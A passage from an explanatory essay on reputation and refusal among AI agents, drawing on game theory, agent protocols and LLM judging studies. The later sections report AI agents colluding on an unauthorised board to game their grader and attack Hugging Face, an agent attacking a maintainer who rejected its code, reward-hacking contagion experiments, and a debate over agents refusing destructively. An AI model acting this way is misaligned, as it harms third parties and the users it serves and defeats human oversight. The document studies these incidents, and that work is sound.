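A free-rider that copies the full signal ends up with 1.7, the same as if it had helped, because it throws away the 1 it saved by refusing. If a signal of 0.2 were enough, an agent would earn more by refusing and signalling than by helping, and agents that copy whoever does well would soon stop helping.

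Tanaka and colleagues then work out when the strategy can resist free-riders that never signal. In each round, an agent is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient, and another round follows with probability ω. If everyone follows the strategy and nobody makes mistakes, each agent earns (b − c)/2 per round on average, over an average of 1/(1 − ω) rounds. A free-rider receives help only until its first turn as a donor, which gives it b/(2 − ω) in total. The strategy earns more if

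ω > 2c/(b + c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, ω must exceed one half, so the game has to last more than two rounds on average. At ω = 0.9, an agent that follows the strategy earns 10 and a free-rider earns about 2.7.

The strategy also resists unconditional helpers, whose spread ruins image scoring. An unconditional helper that fails to help by mistake does not signal. It saves 1 but stays in bad standing until its next turn as a donor, and at ω = 0.9 it misses help worth about 2.5 during that time. An agent that signals loses only the 1 it throws away. Tanaka and colleagues show that signalling after a mistake is worthwhile under the same condition on ω as before, as long as mistakes are rare.

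If s is below c, free-riders will copy the signal, and if it is above about 2.5 in this example, unconditional helpers do better than agents that signal. At exactly s = c, an agent that refuses everybody and always signals earns as much as one that helps, so selection doesn't remove it. If such agents became common, they would spend money on signals and nobody would receive much help. Setting s slightly above c would put them at a disadvantage.

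Signalling throws money away, but simple standing also wastes help after a mistake. In *An Intention Signaling Strategy for Indirect Reciprocity*, Tanaka (2018) simulated groups of 20 agents in which everyone used the same one of these two strategies, with c = 1 and mistakes in up to 10% of attempts to help. The signalling groups lost less of their earnings to mistakes than the standing groups when b was greater than 2.

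This threshold comes from comparing the group's losses under the two rules. Under simple standing, a failed gift loses the group b − c, and the agent that failed then misses one more gift on average before it recovers its standing, so the total loss is 2(b − c). Under intention signalling, the group loses b − c from the failed gift plus the c that the donor throws away, for a total of b, which is the smaller loss when b > 2c.

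Those groups contained no free-riders, so agents signalled only after mistakes. Where there are free-riders, an agent also has to signal after each justified refusal, giving up as much as it would have by helping. A malicious requester could exploit this by asking repeatedly, since each refusal forces the agent to throw away c or lose its standing.

The signal shows that the donor didn't refuse in order to save c, but it doesn't show that the recipient deserved the refusal. An agent with a grudge against an honest competitor might give up 1 to deny that competitor a benefit of 3. For software agents, c is often so small that almost any agent could send the signal, whatever its motive.

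### Do people send the signal and believe it?

Tanaka and colleagues tested the strategy in two experiments with a total of 209 students in Japan. The students played 100 rounds against computer programs that they believed were other people, and were donors for half of the rounds. A donor could give up 5 yen to give the recipient 10, and the computer cancelled 10% of gifts to imitate mistakes. About half the students could also discard the 5 yen whenever they had not given it. The instructions did not describe discarding the money as a signal.

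In the first experiment, students never found out whether a particular donor had helped them, so they couldn't learn from experience that abandoning money was worthwhile. In the second, they saw each donor's choice, and four of the five programs rewarded players who signalled. The table shows how often students abandoned the money.

| Why the recipient got nothing | First experiment | Second experiment |
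|---|---|---|
| The computer cancelled the gift | 57% | 70% |
| The student refused a player in bad standing | 23% | 75% |
| The student refused a player in good standing | 7% | 51% |

Without feedback, students signalled about three times as often after justified refusals as after unjustified ones. Feedback in the second experiment made them signal more in every situation. They now signalled after half of their unjustified refusals, and a signal was only about one and a half times as likely after a justified refusal as after an unjustified one. The students who signalled hadn't gained by refusing, but an observer could no longer tell much from the signal about whether the recipient had deserved the refusal.

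Students also responded to other players' signals. In both experiments, they gave more often to players who had refused and abandoned the money than to those who had refused and kept it. In the first experiment, they gave even more often to players who had helped. In the second, they gave to players who had abandoned the money about as often as to those who had helped.

The remaining students had no signal but saw second-order information. In the first experiment, they gave no more often to players with justified refusals than to players with unjustified ones. In the second, they gave more often to players with justified refusals, but still less often than to helpers. A signal therefore seems to have restored a refuser's standing better than the facts about the recipient did. It may also be easier to use, since students with the signal decided slightly faster in the second experiment (2.2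 seconds against 2.5), although the difference in the first could have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, students who could signal earned 388 yen on average, while those with second-order information earned 440. The recipient gained twice what the donor gave up, and at that ratio mistakes should reduce earnings equally under both strategies. Tanaka suggests that the students who could signal earned less because they kept meeting programmed players who had neither given nor signalled, and so had more occasions to refuse and throw money away. Every partner in these games was a program, so we don't yet know whether the strategy would become common among real people.

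### When a stated reason is credible

A refuser could simply say why it refused. This wastes nothing, but a free-rider can give the same reason without losing anything either. If observers believe the free-rider, it earns 2.7, more than any helper (see the second-to-last comparison in the first table).

Such claims can still be informative for a while. *Theoretical and Empirical Research on Signal of Cooperative Intent* (Ohtsubo, 2025) reports a model in which an easy-to-send signal of cooperative intent is reliable under certain conditions and helps agents choose partners. In the paper's experiment, however, people used the signal whether or not they meant to cooperate, and it lost credibility.

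In the earlier Bayesian example, an unexplained refusal raised the probability that the warehouse agent is a free-rider to 62%. The warehouse agent might then say that the request was harmful. If free-riders give each excuse as often as honest refusers do, the freight agent's estimate should stay at 62%. If free-riders always claim that the request was harmful, the probability rises to 69%, because honest agents have reason to say this in only 5% of cases. An honest refuser who gave this excuse would then look more like a free-rider than if it had given no reason.

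A reason becomes credible when a free-rider risks more by lying than it saves. Let q be the probability that observers expose a false reason, and V the value of the later help that the liar would then lose. A free-rider saves c by refusing and loses qV on average, so lying is worse than helping if

q > c/V

If a free-rider saves c = 1 by refusing and would lose one later gift if exposed, worth 2.7 on average, observers would have to expose 37% of false reasons to deter it. If it would lose ten such gifts, exposing 3.7% would be enough. For a software agent that saves only 0.01 by refusing, exposing 0.37% would be enough even if it would lose only one gift.

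Checking works best when the evidence comes from a source other than the refuser. If the warehouse agent claims that the purchasing agent asked for home addresses, the freight agent can ask to see a signed copy of the request. Even a false claim of inability can be detected, for example when an agent says it has no spare capacity and sells some a minute later. An observer could also send a similar request through another agent and compare the answers.

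Repeated dealings help by increasing V, because a liar has more future help to lose, and by showing how often an agent uses an excuse. In the earlier example, willing agents were unable to meet 2% of harmless requests. An honest agent that receives 20 such requests has only a 0.7% chance of being unable to meet three or more of them. A free-rider can therefore use this excuse once or twice without standing out, but not every time. But counting excuses can make an honest agent look like a free-rider when its difficulties come in clusters, as they do during an outage.

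Heavier penalties can discourage honest refusals, because checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose an agent loses ten gifts, worth 27 in total, when a check contradicts its reason, and 5% of checks wrongly contradict a true reason. If observers check every reason, an honest refuser loses 1.35 on average and saves only 1 by refusing, so it would be better off helping the malicious requester. Observers who want agents to refuse such requests need to make their checks accurate before they raise the penalty.

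### Reasons in agent protocols

Software agents can give each other reasons only if their message format has a place for reasons. A standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) defines a "refuse" message that consists of the requested action and a reason for not doing it. In the standard's example, an agent declines to book a flight because the requester's account doesn't have enough money.

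FIPA distinguishes "refuse" from "failure", which an agent sends when it has tried and failed, and from "not-understood". But "refuse" covers several kinds of reason. An agent sends it if any precondition of the action is missing, for instance because the agent doesn't know the answer or the requester lacks the necessary privilege. An agent also sends it when unwilling to let the other agent know something. In each case the sender formally declares that the action is not feasible. An agent that can help but objects to the request has to present its objection as a missing precondition.

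The standard also does little to stop a free-rider from hiding why it refused. The stated reason can be the logical constant "true", which conveys nothing. The formal definition requires the sender to believe the stated reason but does not require that reason to have caused the refusal, so a free-rider could cite an expired password that it would otherwise have overlooked. FIPA left open how to test whether an agent's messages match its beliefs, and for ordinary statements the standard lets receivers decide how far to trust the sender.

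The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is a current standard for the same kind of exchange. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it, that version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so a requester sees the progress of its task but not the agent's memory, tools or plans.

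A task in A2A is in one of nine states, four of which are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, an agent uses "rejected" when it "can't or won't proceed". The protocol separates an agent that tried and failed from one that declined, but the "rejected" state doesn't show whether the agent was unable or unwilling to proceed. The agent can attach a text message to the state, but other programs have to interpret the text.

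A requester that wants to ask why its task was rejected has to start a new task that refers to the old one, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows no further messages to a task in a final state, such as "rejected". An agent may also answer a simple request with a direct message instead of creating a task, and a refusal sent this way has no "rejected" state.

Third parties see even less, because the specification requires servers to show each client only the tasks it has permission to see. The freight agent would therefore normally learn of the warehouse agent's refusal from one of the two agents involved, and the purchasing agent may misrepresent it.

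In August 2024, OpenAI added a separate refusal field to the developer interface for its language models, so that a program could recognise a refusal without interpreting the answer. The field contained the model's own words, not a category of reason. How much an observer learns from it therefore depends on the model, and some of the models that Li and colleagues tested rarely gave a reason.

### Cannot, may not and will not

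A refuser might say it "cannot" help because it lacks the means, "may not" because it lacks permission, or "will not" because it objects to the request or wants to free-ride. The table shows what would support each claim and how an honest requester can respond.

| Claim | What would support it | What an honest requester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot | Records of the agent's capacity, or its later conduct | Try again later, or ask another agent |
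| May not | The rule, or confirmation from whoever set it | Ask that person or organisation for permission |
| Will not | The request itself and the requester's record | Change the request or explain its purpose |

If an agent returns the same error whatever its reason for refusing, the requester may keep asking an agent that has objected on principle, or give up on one that was only busy. The requester may also tell others that a busy agent is uncooperative.

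A single error code also makes it harder for an observer to know what to check. Suppose it sees 100 refusals, of which 40 are due to inability, 30 to a lack of permission, 20 to harmful requests and 10 to free-riding. If they all have the same code, each refusal has a 10% chance of being defection, and the observer doesn't know whether to look into capacity, permissions or the request. With a separate code for each of the three legitimate reasons, a free-rider has to claim one of them. If all ten free-riders choose "cannot", they make up 10 of the 50 refusals with that code, and the observer could catch them by checking capacity records. If they spread themselves evenly across the codes, the observer learns little from the codes alone, but it still knows which claim to check for each refusal.

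A2A's error messages come closer to these distinctions than its task states do. They include separate categories for temporary unavailability and missing permissions, and each error contains a machine-readable code, a message for people and, optionally, structured details. However, "missing permissions" means that the requester lacks authorisation, and there is no equivalent category for an agent whose own operator has forbidden it to help. A2A allows extensions, so developers could add one, but observers would benefit only if agents from different organisations used the same codes.

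### Refusals that agents cannot fully explain

Sometimes the explanation would reveal what the refusal is meant to protect. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for customer records by name. If the warehouse agent answers "no such customer" for some names and "not authorised" for others, the purchasing agent can work out which of those people are customers without seeing a single record.

The A2A specification therefore advises servers not to distinguish between "does not exist" and "not authorized" when a client asks for something it isn't allowed to see. Using one error for both protects people outside the exchange, though it makes the refusal harder to judge. The agent has to give the same answer whether or not it has something to hide. If the conference agent from the first section said "I can't discuss that" about plagiarism only when a paper was under suspicion, the reply could reveal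 the suspicion.

A detailed reason can also help an attacker improve its next attempt. The specification recommends that errors contain information that helps clients resolve the problem, which is useful to an honest requester that has left out a form. But a malicious requester that learns which phrase led to the refusal can remove it and try again.

The refuser could send the requester a general code for its reason and keep a record of the request and the full reason for an auditor both sides trust. To show that it didn't invent the reason later, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record when it refuses. Any later change to the record would change the fingerprint, and the fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents if the refuser mixes in a long random number. The auditor would still have to check whether the reason was true.

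Without an auditor, the refuser can still use Tanaka and colleagues' signal, which reveals nothing about the requester or the data. The refuser could give the money to a charity instead of throwing it away. Observers would then have to check that none of it returned to the refuser, since a free-rider that recovered part of the money would again gain by refusing.

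## Refusing a harmful request from a requester in good standing

Suppose the purchasing agent has a spotless record when it asks the warehouse agent for customers' home addresses, and the warehouse agent refuses. Every observer sees the whole exchange and agrees about everyone's standing, so private opinions and false reports can't mislead them. All four classical rules would still condemn the warehouse agent, because they condemn refusing to help a recipient in good standing.

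The rules can't do better because help in the donation game is always the same and harms nobody, so refusals can differ only in who the donor and the recipient are. But AI agents often refuse because of what someone asks for. Most of the refusals that Li and colleagues sorted, for example, appealed to ethics.

### Who asks and what they ask for

A rule that takes the request into account could require the donor to refuse, whoever asks, if meeting the request would harm third parties more than it benefits the requester. Otherwise, simple standing would apply. The table compares this content-based rule with the two second-order rules.

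| Requester's standing | Request | Donor's act | Simple standing | Stern judging | Content-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Harmless | Helps | good | good | good |
| Good | Harmless | Refuses | bad | bad | bad |
| Good | Harmful | Helps | good | good | bad |
| Good | Harmful | Refuses | bad | bad | good |
| Bad | Harmless | Helps | good | bad | good |
| Bad | Harmless | Refuses | good | good | good |
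| Bad | Harmful | Helps | good | bad | bad |
| Bad | Harmful | Refuses | good | good | good |

When a requester in good standing asks for something harmful, both second-order rules, simple standing and stern judging, lead to the wrong judgment whether the agent helps or refuses. The agent gets a good reputation for handing over the addresses and a bad one for refusing. Under simple standing, an agent also gets a good reputation for helping a known bad actor do harm. Under stern judging it gets a bad one, but only because of the requester's record, and it would get the same bad reputation for giving that requester something harmless.

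These verdicts also give agents the wrong incentives. If b = 3, c = 1 and the warehouse agent has a 0.9 chance of next needing help from a discriminator, then under either second-order rule it ends up 1.7 better off handing over the addresses than refusing. The two agents gain 2 between them, but if the leak does customers 50 units of harm, the net loss is 48. Under the content-based rule, handing over the addresses would leave the warehouse agent 3.7 worse off than refusing, because it would give up 1 and lose its good standing.

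The purchasing agent, meanwhile, doesn't lose standing by asking, because in the classical models an agent's standing changes only when it acts as a donor. A malicious requester therefore keeps its good standing however often it asks, and can take the same request to the next agent.

Observers could judge the request as well as the response. If asking for home addresses puts the purchasing agent in bad standing before anyone judges the response, even simple standing excuses the refusal. But an honest agent that asks for something harmful without realising it, for instance because somebody has tricked it, would lose its standing too. Free-riders would also have more to gain from lying, since a false claim about the request would both excuse their refusal and discredit the requester.

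Standing remains useful as evidence of what a requester will do with the help. Let p be the probability that the requester is malicious and h the harm it would then do. On average, helping does more good than harm if b − c is greater than p × h, so the donor should refuse when

p > (b − c)/h

With h = 50, the threshold is 4%. Suppose 2% of agents in good standing and 30% of those in bad standing are malicious. Honest and malicious agents ask for delivery times equally often, so such a request doesn't change these probabilities. The warehouse agent should help if the requester is in good standing and refuse if it isn't.

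Now suppose that malicious agents ask for home addresses in half of their requests and honest agents in 1% of theirs. After such a request, the probability that the requester is malicious rises to 51% for an agent in good standing and 96% for one in bad standing. The warehouse agent should refuse both. Almost half of the agents in good standing that ask for addresses are honest, but refusing them is still justified because the warehouse agent can't tell which ones they are. An observer should judge the refusal by what the warehouse agent could have known, even if the requester later turns out to be honest.

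### When the group decides who is good

The content-based rule works only if observers object to the harm. The observers in an agent's group determine its standing, so a group intent on wrongdoing can treat an agent that refuses on grounds of conscience as a defector.

Suppose that a share w of the discriminators an agent may later need support the wrongdoing. They help only agents that joined in, while the others help only agents that refused. Compared with refusing, joining in gains an agent

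0.9 × b × (2w − 1) − c

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is positive once w exceeds about 69%. That share counts only the agents that an agent will deal with, so outsiders' disapproval makes no difference to it if it never meets them. If an agent deals only with the group, w is 1 and it gains 1.7 by joining, the same amount it would gain by helping in a good cause.

The group's rule also affects whether other members will keep helping the refuser. Under simple standing, a member that privately agrees with the refuser can keep helping it without losing standing, but under stern judging that member would lose standing too, so dissenters have a reason to stop helping one another.

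### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

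OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they worked on cybersecurity tasks, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, and they used the board to look for ways to trick the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program.

The agents on the board helped one another to cheat, and then to attack a company that had no say there. They cooperated well among themselves, sharing discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. An observer who applied simple standing only within the group would therefore have found little to condemn.

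Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When the attack began, 533 agents had spent at least four hours on the board, and over 90% of them soon joined in.

But few agents gave their peers as a reason. Among 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it. Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour, influenced 25, and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. An AI model assigned these labels, with some agents given more than one, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced it.

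The participation of hundreds of peers was also not strong evidence that the attack was acceptable. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same research model, so the same reasoning mistake could recur in all of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model, and that safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups.

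The pressure was more open when agents on the board called for a sacrifice. In some experiments, an agent had to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. The most active coordinator appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, reasoning that "we should obey collective", and then tried to delay by two hours. Another replied that its own chances were already ruined and that the result would "save hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". The reluctant agent apparently decided to go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

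Another agent still had a very large budget and worried that it would lose its chance of success. Others told it to sacrifice itself immediately, and it agreed. Some messages were less insistent. In one case, the agent giving permission told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning near-certain failure of the volunteer's task.

The demand to honour a commitment implied that withdrawing would let the group down. It would put just as much pressure on an agent that withdrew because it had come to think the project was wrong.

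### Refusals on the message board

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part at all after concluding that another agent was engaged in malicious activity. They record no response from its peers and don't say whether it told them it was refusing, so the incident doesn't show how the group would have treated an agent that refused openly. About 500 agents on the board never joined the attack, but the investigators give no reason, and some of these agents may have stopped running before it began.

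Other agents drew narrower limits. One decided not to shut down or delete any of the company's machines because of the ethical risks, but otherwise carried on. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but was unsure whether this was appropriate and asked the board for consent or a veto. A fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea.

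This objection may have succeeded partly because of who made it. The objector seems to have been the agent that had earlier found working Hugging Face login details, since their names differ only in a capital letter. If so, it was a prominent contributor whose loyalty nobody had reason to doubt. The first agent had also invited objections before it acted. On other occasions, agents treated silence as consent. One announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

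An agent that objected could also have alerted a human, but Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered this, and none that did it. Some apparently thought it wasn't their task, some saw no way to reach anyone, and some took their concerns to the board instead. The investigators may have missed other refusals, because they relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts and these models made mistakes.

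Anthropic (2026) describes a separate incident in which an agent did punish someone for turning it down. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Anyone who read only the attack would have seen only the agent's account of whether the refusal was fair.

### Do agents follow their peers?

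We can't tell from the Hugging Face incident how much the agents' peers influenced them, because there was no comparison group without a message board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports controlled comparisons from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents from tricking the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent had to either submit work that failed the test or decline.

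Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions from the previous round, and an automatic check labelled those that passed "accepted". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Because the test was faulty, the shared record showed a good mark for agents that cheated and a bad one for agents that worked honestly. A group bent on wrongdoing would give the same marks, but here no group had agreed to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates whose work had failed the test, 14% of them cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

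Removing the approval reduced cheating but did not stop it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test, so some agents may have been copying a method rather than following a norm.

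Open dissent worked better, but only if it came early. When a cheat carried no label, 54 of 84 agents copied it. This fell to 18 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule. In a similar experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

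Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after agents were first able to copy a planted cheater, 30% were cheating if the honest agents had stayed silent, and 12% if they had posted warnings. An agent that refuses silently avoids cheating itself but does little to stop others from cheating.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so models can resist such pressure. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The setting may therefore affect which model resists best.

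Nobody asked these agents to cheat, and the cheating harmed no third party. The experiments therefore measure how readily agents follow an example, which may differ from how readily they agree to a harmful request. Vaid did not test whether agents thought less of a teammate that refused to cheat.

### Developers' rules on requests from other agents

Developers can try to protect a model from such pressure by specifying whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority and sets out how the model should resolve conflicts. Instructions can come from OpenAI, developers, users and other sources. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a 2024 version that placed tools below those three named sources. By default, that version required models to treat instructions in quoted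 text and tool outputs as information rather than commands to follow.

Under that default, an agent that reads another's message through a tool would be free to ignore any request in it. On the message board, many agents instead took on the tasks that coordinators assigned them. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have mistaken these assignments for instructions. One researcher told Wijk's team that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain this.

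Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Claude is meant to help the people it works with or on behalf of, and society, while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical or deceptive. This limit applies to what Claude does, whoever asks. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticises the document for giving little consideration to communication between agents and between models.

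A chain of command determines whether an agent has to obey its peers, but not whether it may choose to help them. Much of the influence on the message board came from shared discoveries and appeals to the common good. An agent could treat every message as information rather than an order and still decide that joining the attack would help its peers, so it also needs a limit on the act itself.

### Declining without doing damage

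An agent with good reason to refuse can still refuse in an unacceptable way. In the donation game, a refusal leaves the recipient no worse off than before, but an agent with access to someone's computer systems can also cause harm when it refuses. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, November 2026) argues that an agent may decline a task but should not harm the user in the process. Its examples of such harm include locking people out of their own systems and writing notes to memory that prevent other copies of the agent from completing the task.

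According to hadad, the agent should simply say it can't help, or a safeguard should stop it and notify the user. The company that provides the agent, not the agent itself, can then decide whether to ban the account or, in severe cases, notify the authorities.

One argument for this limit is that a model that learns in training to sabotage people whenever it thinks this is warranted may do so in cases its designers never intended. Attackers could also exploit this behaviour to shut down a company's systems, just by planting a file that makes an innocent employee look like a criminal. Even without an attacker, hadad warns, an agent might mistake routine maintenance at a hospital for an attack and lock doctors out of medical records. Developers train models to hold firm when people argue with a refusal, so the staff might not be able to convince the agent that it was wrong.

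The best argument for doing more than declining is that declining may prevent nothing. The models that Li and colleagues tested complied, at least in part, with 21% of harmful prompts. If a requester tries ten agents that each independently comply at this rate, there is a 91% chance that at least one will help. An agent that could have stopped the requester permanently, but only declined, then bears some responsibility for what follows. As far as the investigators record, the agent that kept away from the Hugging Face attack did nothing to slow it down.

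hadad replies that serious wrongdoers can isolate their agents so that a lockout does nothing, which leaves legitimate users to bear most of the burden. Simple arithmetic points the same way. Suppose that one task in 1,000 is malicious, and that an agent recognises 90% of malicious tasks but also mistakes 1% of harmless ones for malicious. It would lock out about 11 innocent users for every wrongdoer. Lockouts would then do more good than harm only if stopping one wrongdoer prevented more than 11 times the damage of a wrongful lockout.

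A planned mass killing would easily pass that test, and hadad allows that "certain very extreme cases" may be exceptions. But the exception brings back the security problem, because an attacker can plant evidence of a planned massacre as easily as evidence of a theft.

An agent can also try to prevent harm without sabotaging anyone by declining, reporting the request to the company that provides the agent, and warning other agents, as the honest agents did in Vaid's experiments. If the warning is mistaken, others can check it and disregard it, whereas a lockout takes effect before anyone can object. However, an agent can only report a request if it can reach someone, and some of the agents on OpenAI's message board saw no way to reach a human.

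## How language models judge refusals

An agent that runs on a language model may rely on that model to judge a refusal. Nobody gave the model an assessment rule, so researchers have to infer one from its answers. They describe a refusal, state the model's earlier assessment of the person refused, and ask it to assess the refuser.

### Which rule the verdicts resemble

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 43,200 short descriptions each. Each description told the model that it had earlier formed a good or bad opinion of one person, and that a second person then chose to help or not to help the first. The model had to judge the second person "good" or "bad". The descriptions combined five wordings, 16 names from four world regions and nine contexts, including no context and a request for money to eat.

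This gives four approval probabilities per model, one for each combination of act and recipient. Under each classical rule, all four are 0 or 1. A model that approves all help, no refusals of good recipients and half of refusals of bad recipients is therefore midway between image scoring and simple standing.

The models largely agreed about good recipients. Nineteen approved nearly all help for them, and 20 approved at most a quarter of refusals to help them. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which approved nearly everything. Fifteen models approved at least 95% of help for bad recipients, but approval of refusing a bad recipient ranged from 1% to 84%, with a median of 50%. The table shows how often 12 of the models approved of the donor.

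| Model | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 46% | 0% | 1% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 0% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 3% | 31% |
| Grok 2 | 72% | 0% | 51% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 3% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84% | 3% | 68% |
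| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 2% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 84% |

Phi-3.5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku come close to image scoring. Gemma 2 27B mixes image scoring with shunning, and only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to stern judging. Most of the others lie between image scoring and simple standing. By the standard of simple standing, GPT-4o condemned 31% of justified refusals and excused 20% of unjustified ones.

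In most families, the newer or larger model was closer to simple standing. Approval of refusing a bad recipient rose from 3% to 53% between the two Phi models and from 30% to 68% between the two DeepSeek models. In the Gemma family, it fell from 50% to 1% as the model got larger. The models compared often differ in both age and size. For example, Mistral Large came closer to simple standing than Mistral Small, but the tested version of Large was two months older.

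Part of the shift is also general leniency, since GPT-4o approved more refusals than GPT-3.5 Turbo whoever the recipient was. The gap between the last two columns is the relevant measure of recognising justified refusals, and it grew from 28 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 49 in GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1 had a gap of 66 points, although it approved about as many refusals of bad recipients as GPT-4o did.

### What the verdicts would do to cooperation

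Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that adopt a model's opinions wholesale. Their 100 agents played the donation game with b five times as large as c. Each agent helped everybody, nobody, or only those in good standing, and tended to copy agents that earned more. Attempts to help failed 1% of the time, and so did assessments. The cooperation index is the long-run share of encounters in which the donor helps. When everybody shares the same opinions, it takes these values near the four rules:

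| Rule near which the verdicts lie | Cooperation index |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | 0.51 |
| Shunning | 0.24 |

Llama 3.3 70B therefore produced the most cooperation, and most other models fell between 0.5 and 0.75. GPT-4o was close to simple standing but produced less cooperation than that would suggest, because agents could sometimes refuse good recipients and keep a good reputation.

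The worked example from the section on assessment rules shows what these percentages do to a donor's incentives. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 0.9 chance of next needing a discriminator, good standing is worth 2.7. Helping a bad recipient instead of refusing it gains the donor

2.7 × (approval of helping − approval of refusing) − 1

A selfish donor therefore refuses bad recipients only if the model's approval rate for helping them is less than 37 percentage points above its approval rate for refusing them. Seven of the 21 models meet this condition. One of them, Llama 2 7B, approves so many refusals that a selfish donor does best by refusing everybody. The other six would reward a donor for refusing only bad recipients: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Grok 2, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Gemini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet misses the cutoff by half a percentage point. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is the judge, a donor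 that refuses a known free-rider gets a payoff about 1.2 lower than one that helps it.

The ranking reverses when agents keep private opinions. Llama 3.3 70B drops from the most cooperation to almost none, because under stern judging a disagreement about a recipient leads to disagreements about everyone who deals with that recipient. Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a moderate level of cooperation because its verdicts depend little on the recipient. Almost every rule fails in this setting except those near image scoring. Simple standing fails too, and it also failed to evolve in the 2018 simulations by Hilbe and colleagues.

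Pires and colleagues model a case between these extremes, in which agents copy one another's opinions. After t rounds of gossip per agent, a fraction e^(−t) of the original disagreement remains, which is 37% after one round and 5% after three.

The best judge therefore depends on how agents get their information. If the freight agent and the customs agent send the same record to the same model, they will usually get the same verdict, as under public assessment. If each sends its own partial record or uses a different model, they will often disagree. An operator that picks the most discriminating model without checking how its agents get their information could get less cooperation than it would from an older model that ignores the recipient's record.

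### Names, contexts and missing verdicts

Changing only the names can change a model's verdict on the same refusal. On average, the models approved of the refusal more often when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman. Verdicts also shifted with the region the names suggested, especially when donor and recipient seemed to come from different regions. The largest differences by gender or region were almost 10%.

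Context had a larger effect, making the models almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the description named a concrete need and stated that the recipient would gain more than the donor gave up. Unlike the effect of names, some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because refusing someone who needs money to eat gives more reason to doubt the donor's goodwill than refusing someone who merely "needs help".

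Some models often gave no usable verdict. Llama 2 13B mostly broke the required format, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 tended to decline to judge, particularly when the donor had refused and the description didn't say what helping would involve. Pires and colleagues excluded these answers, so Claude's 62% covers only the cases it judged. The excluded cases may be the ones people would rate as neutral.

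The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so a figure near 50% means that a model approved about half of the descriptions and condemned the rest, not that it was neutral. The Japanese participants in the experiments by Yamamoto and colleagues mostly rated a justified refusal in the middle of the scale. One of these models would instead fully approve or fully condemn the refuser, depending partly on the wording of the description.

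### Steering the verdict with a prompt

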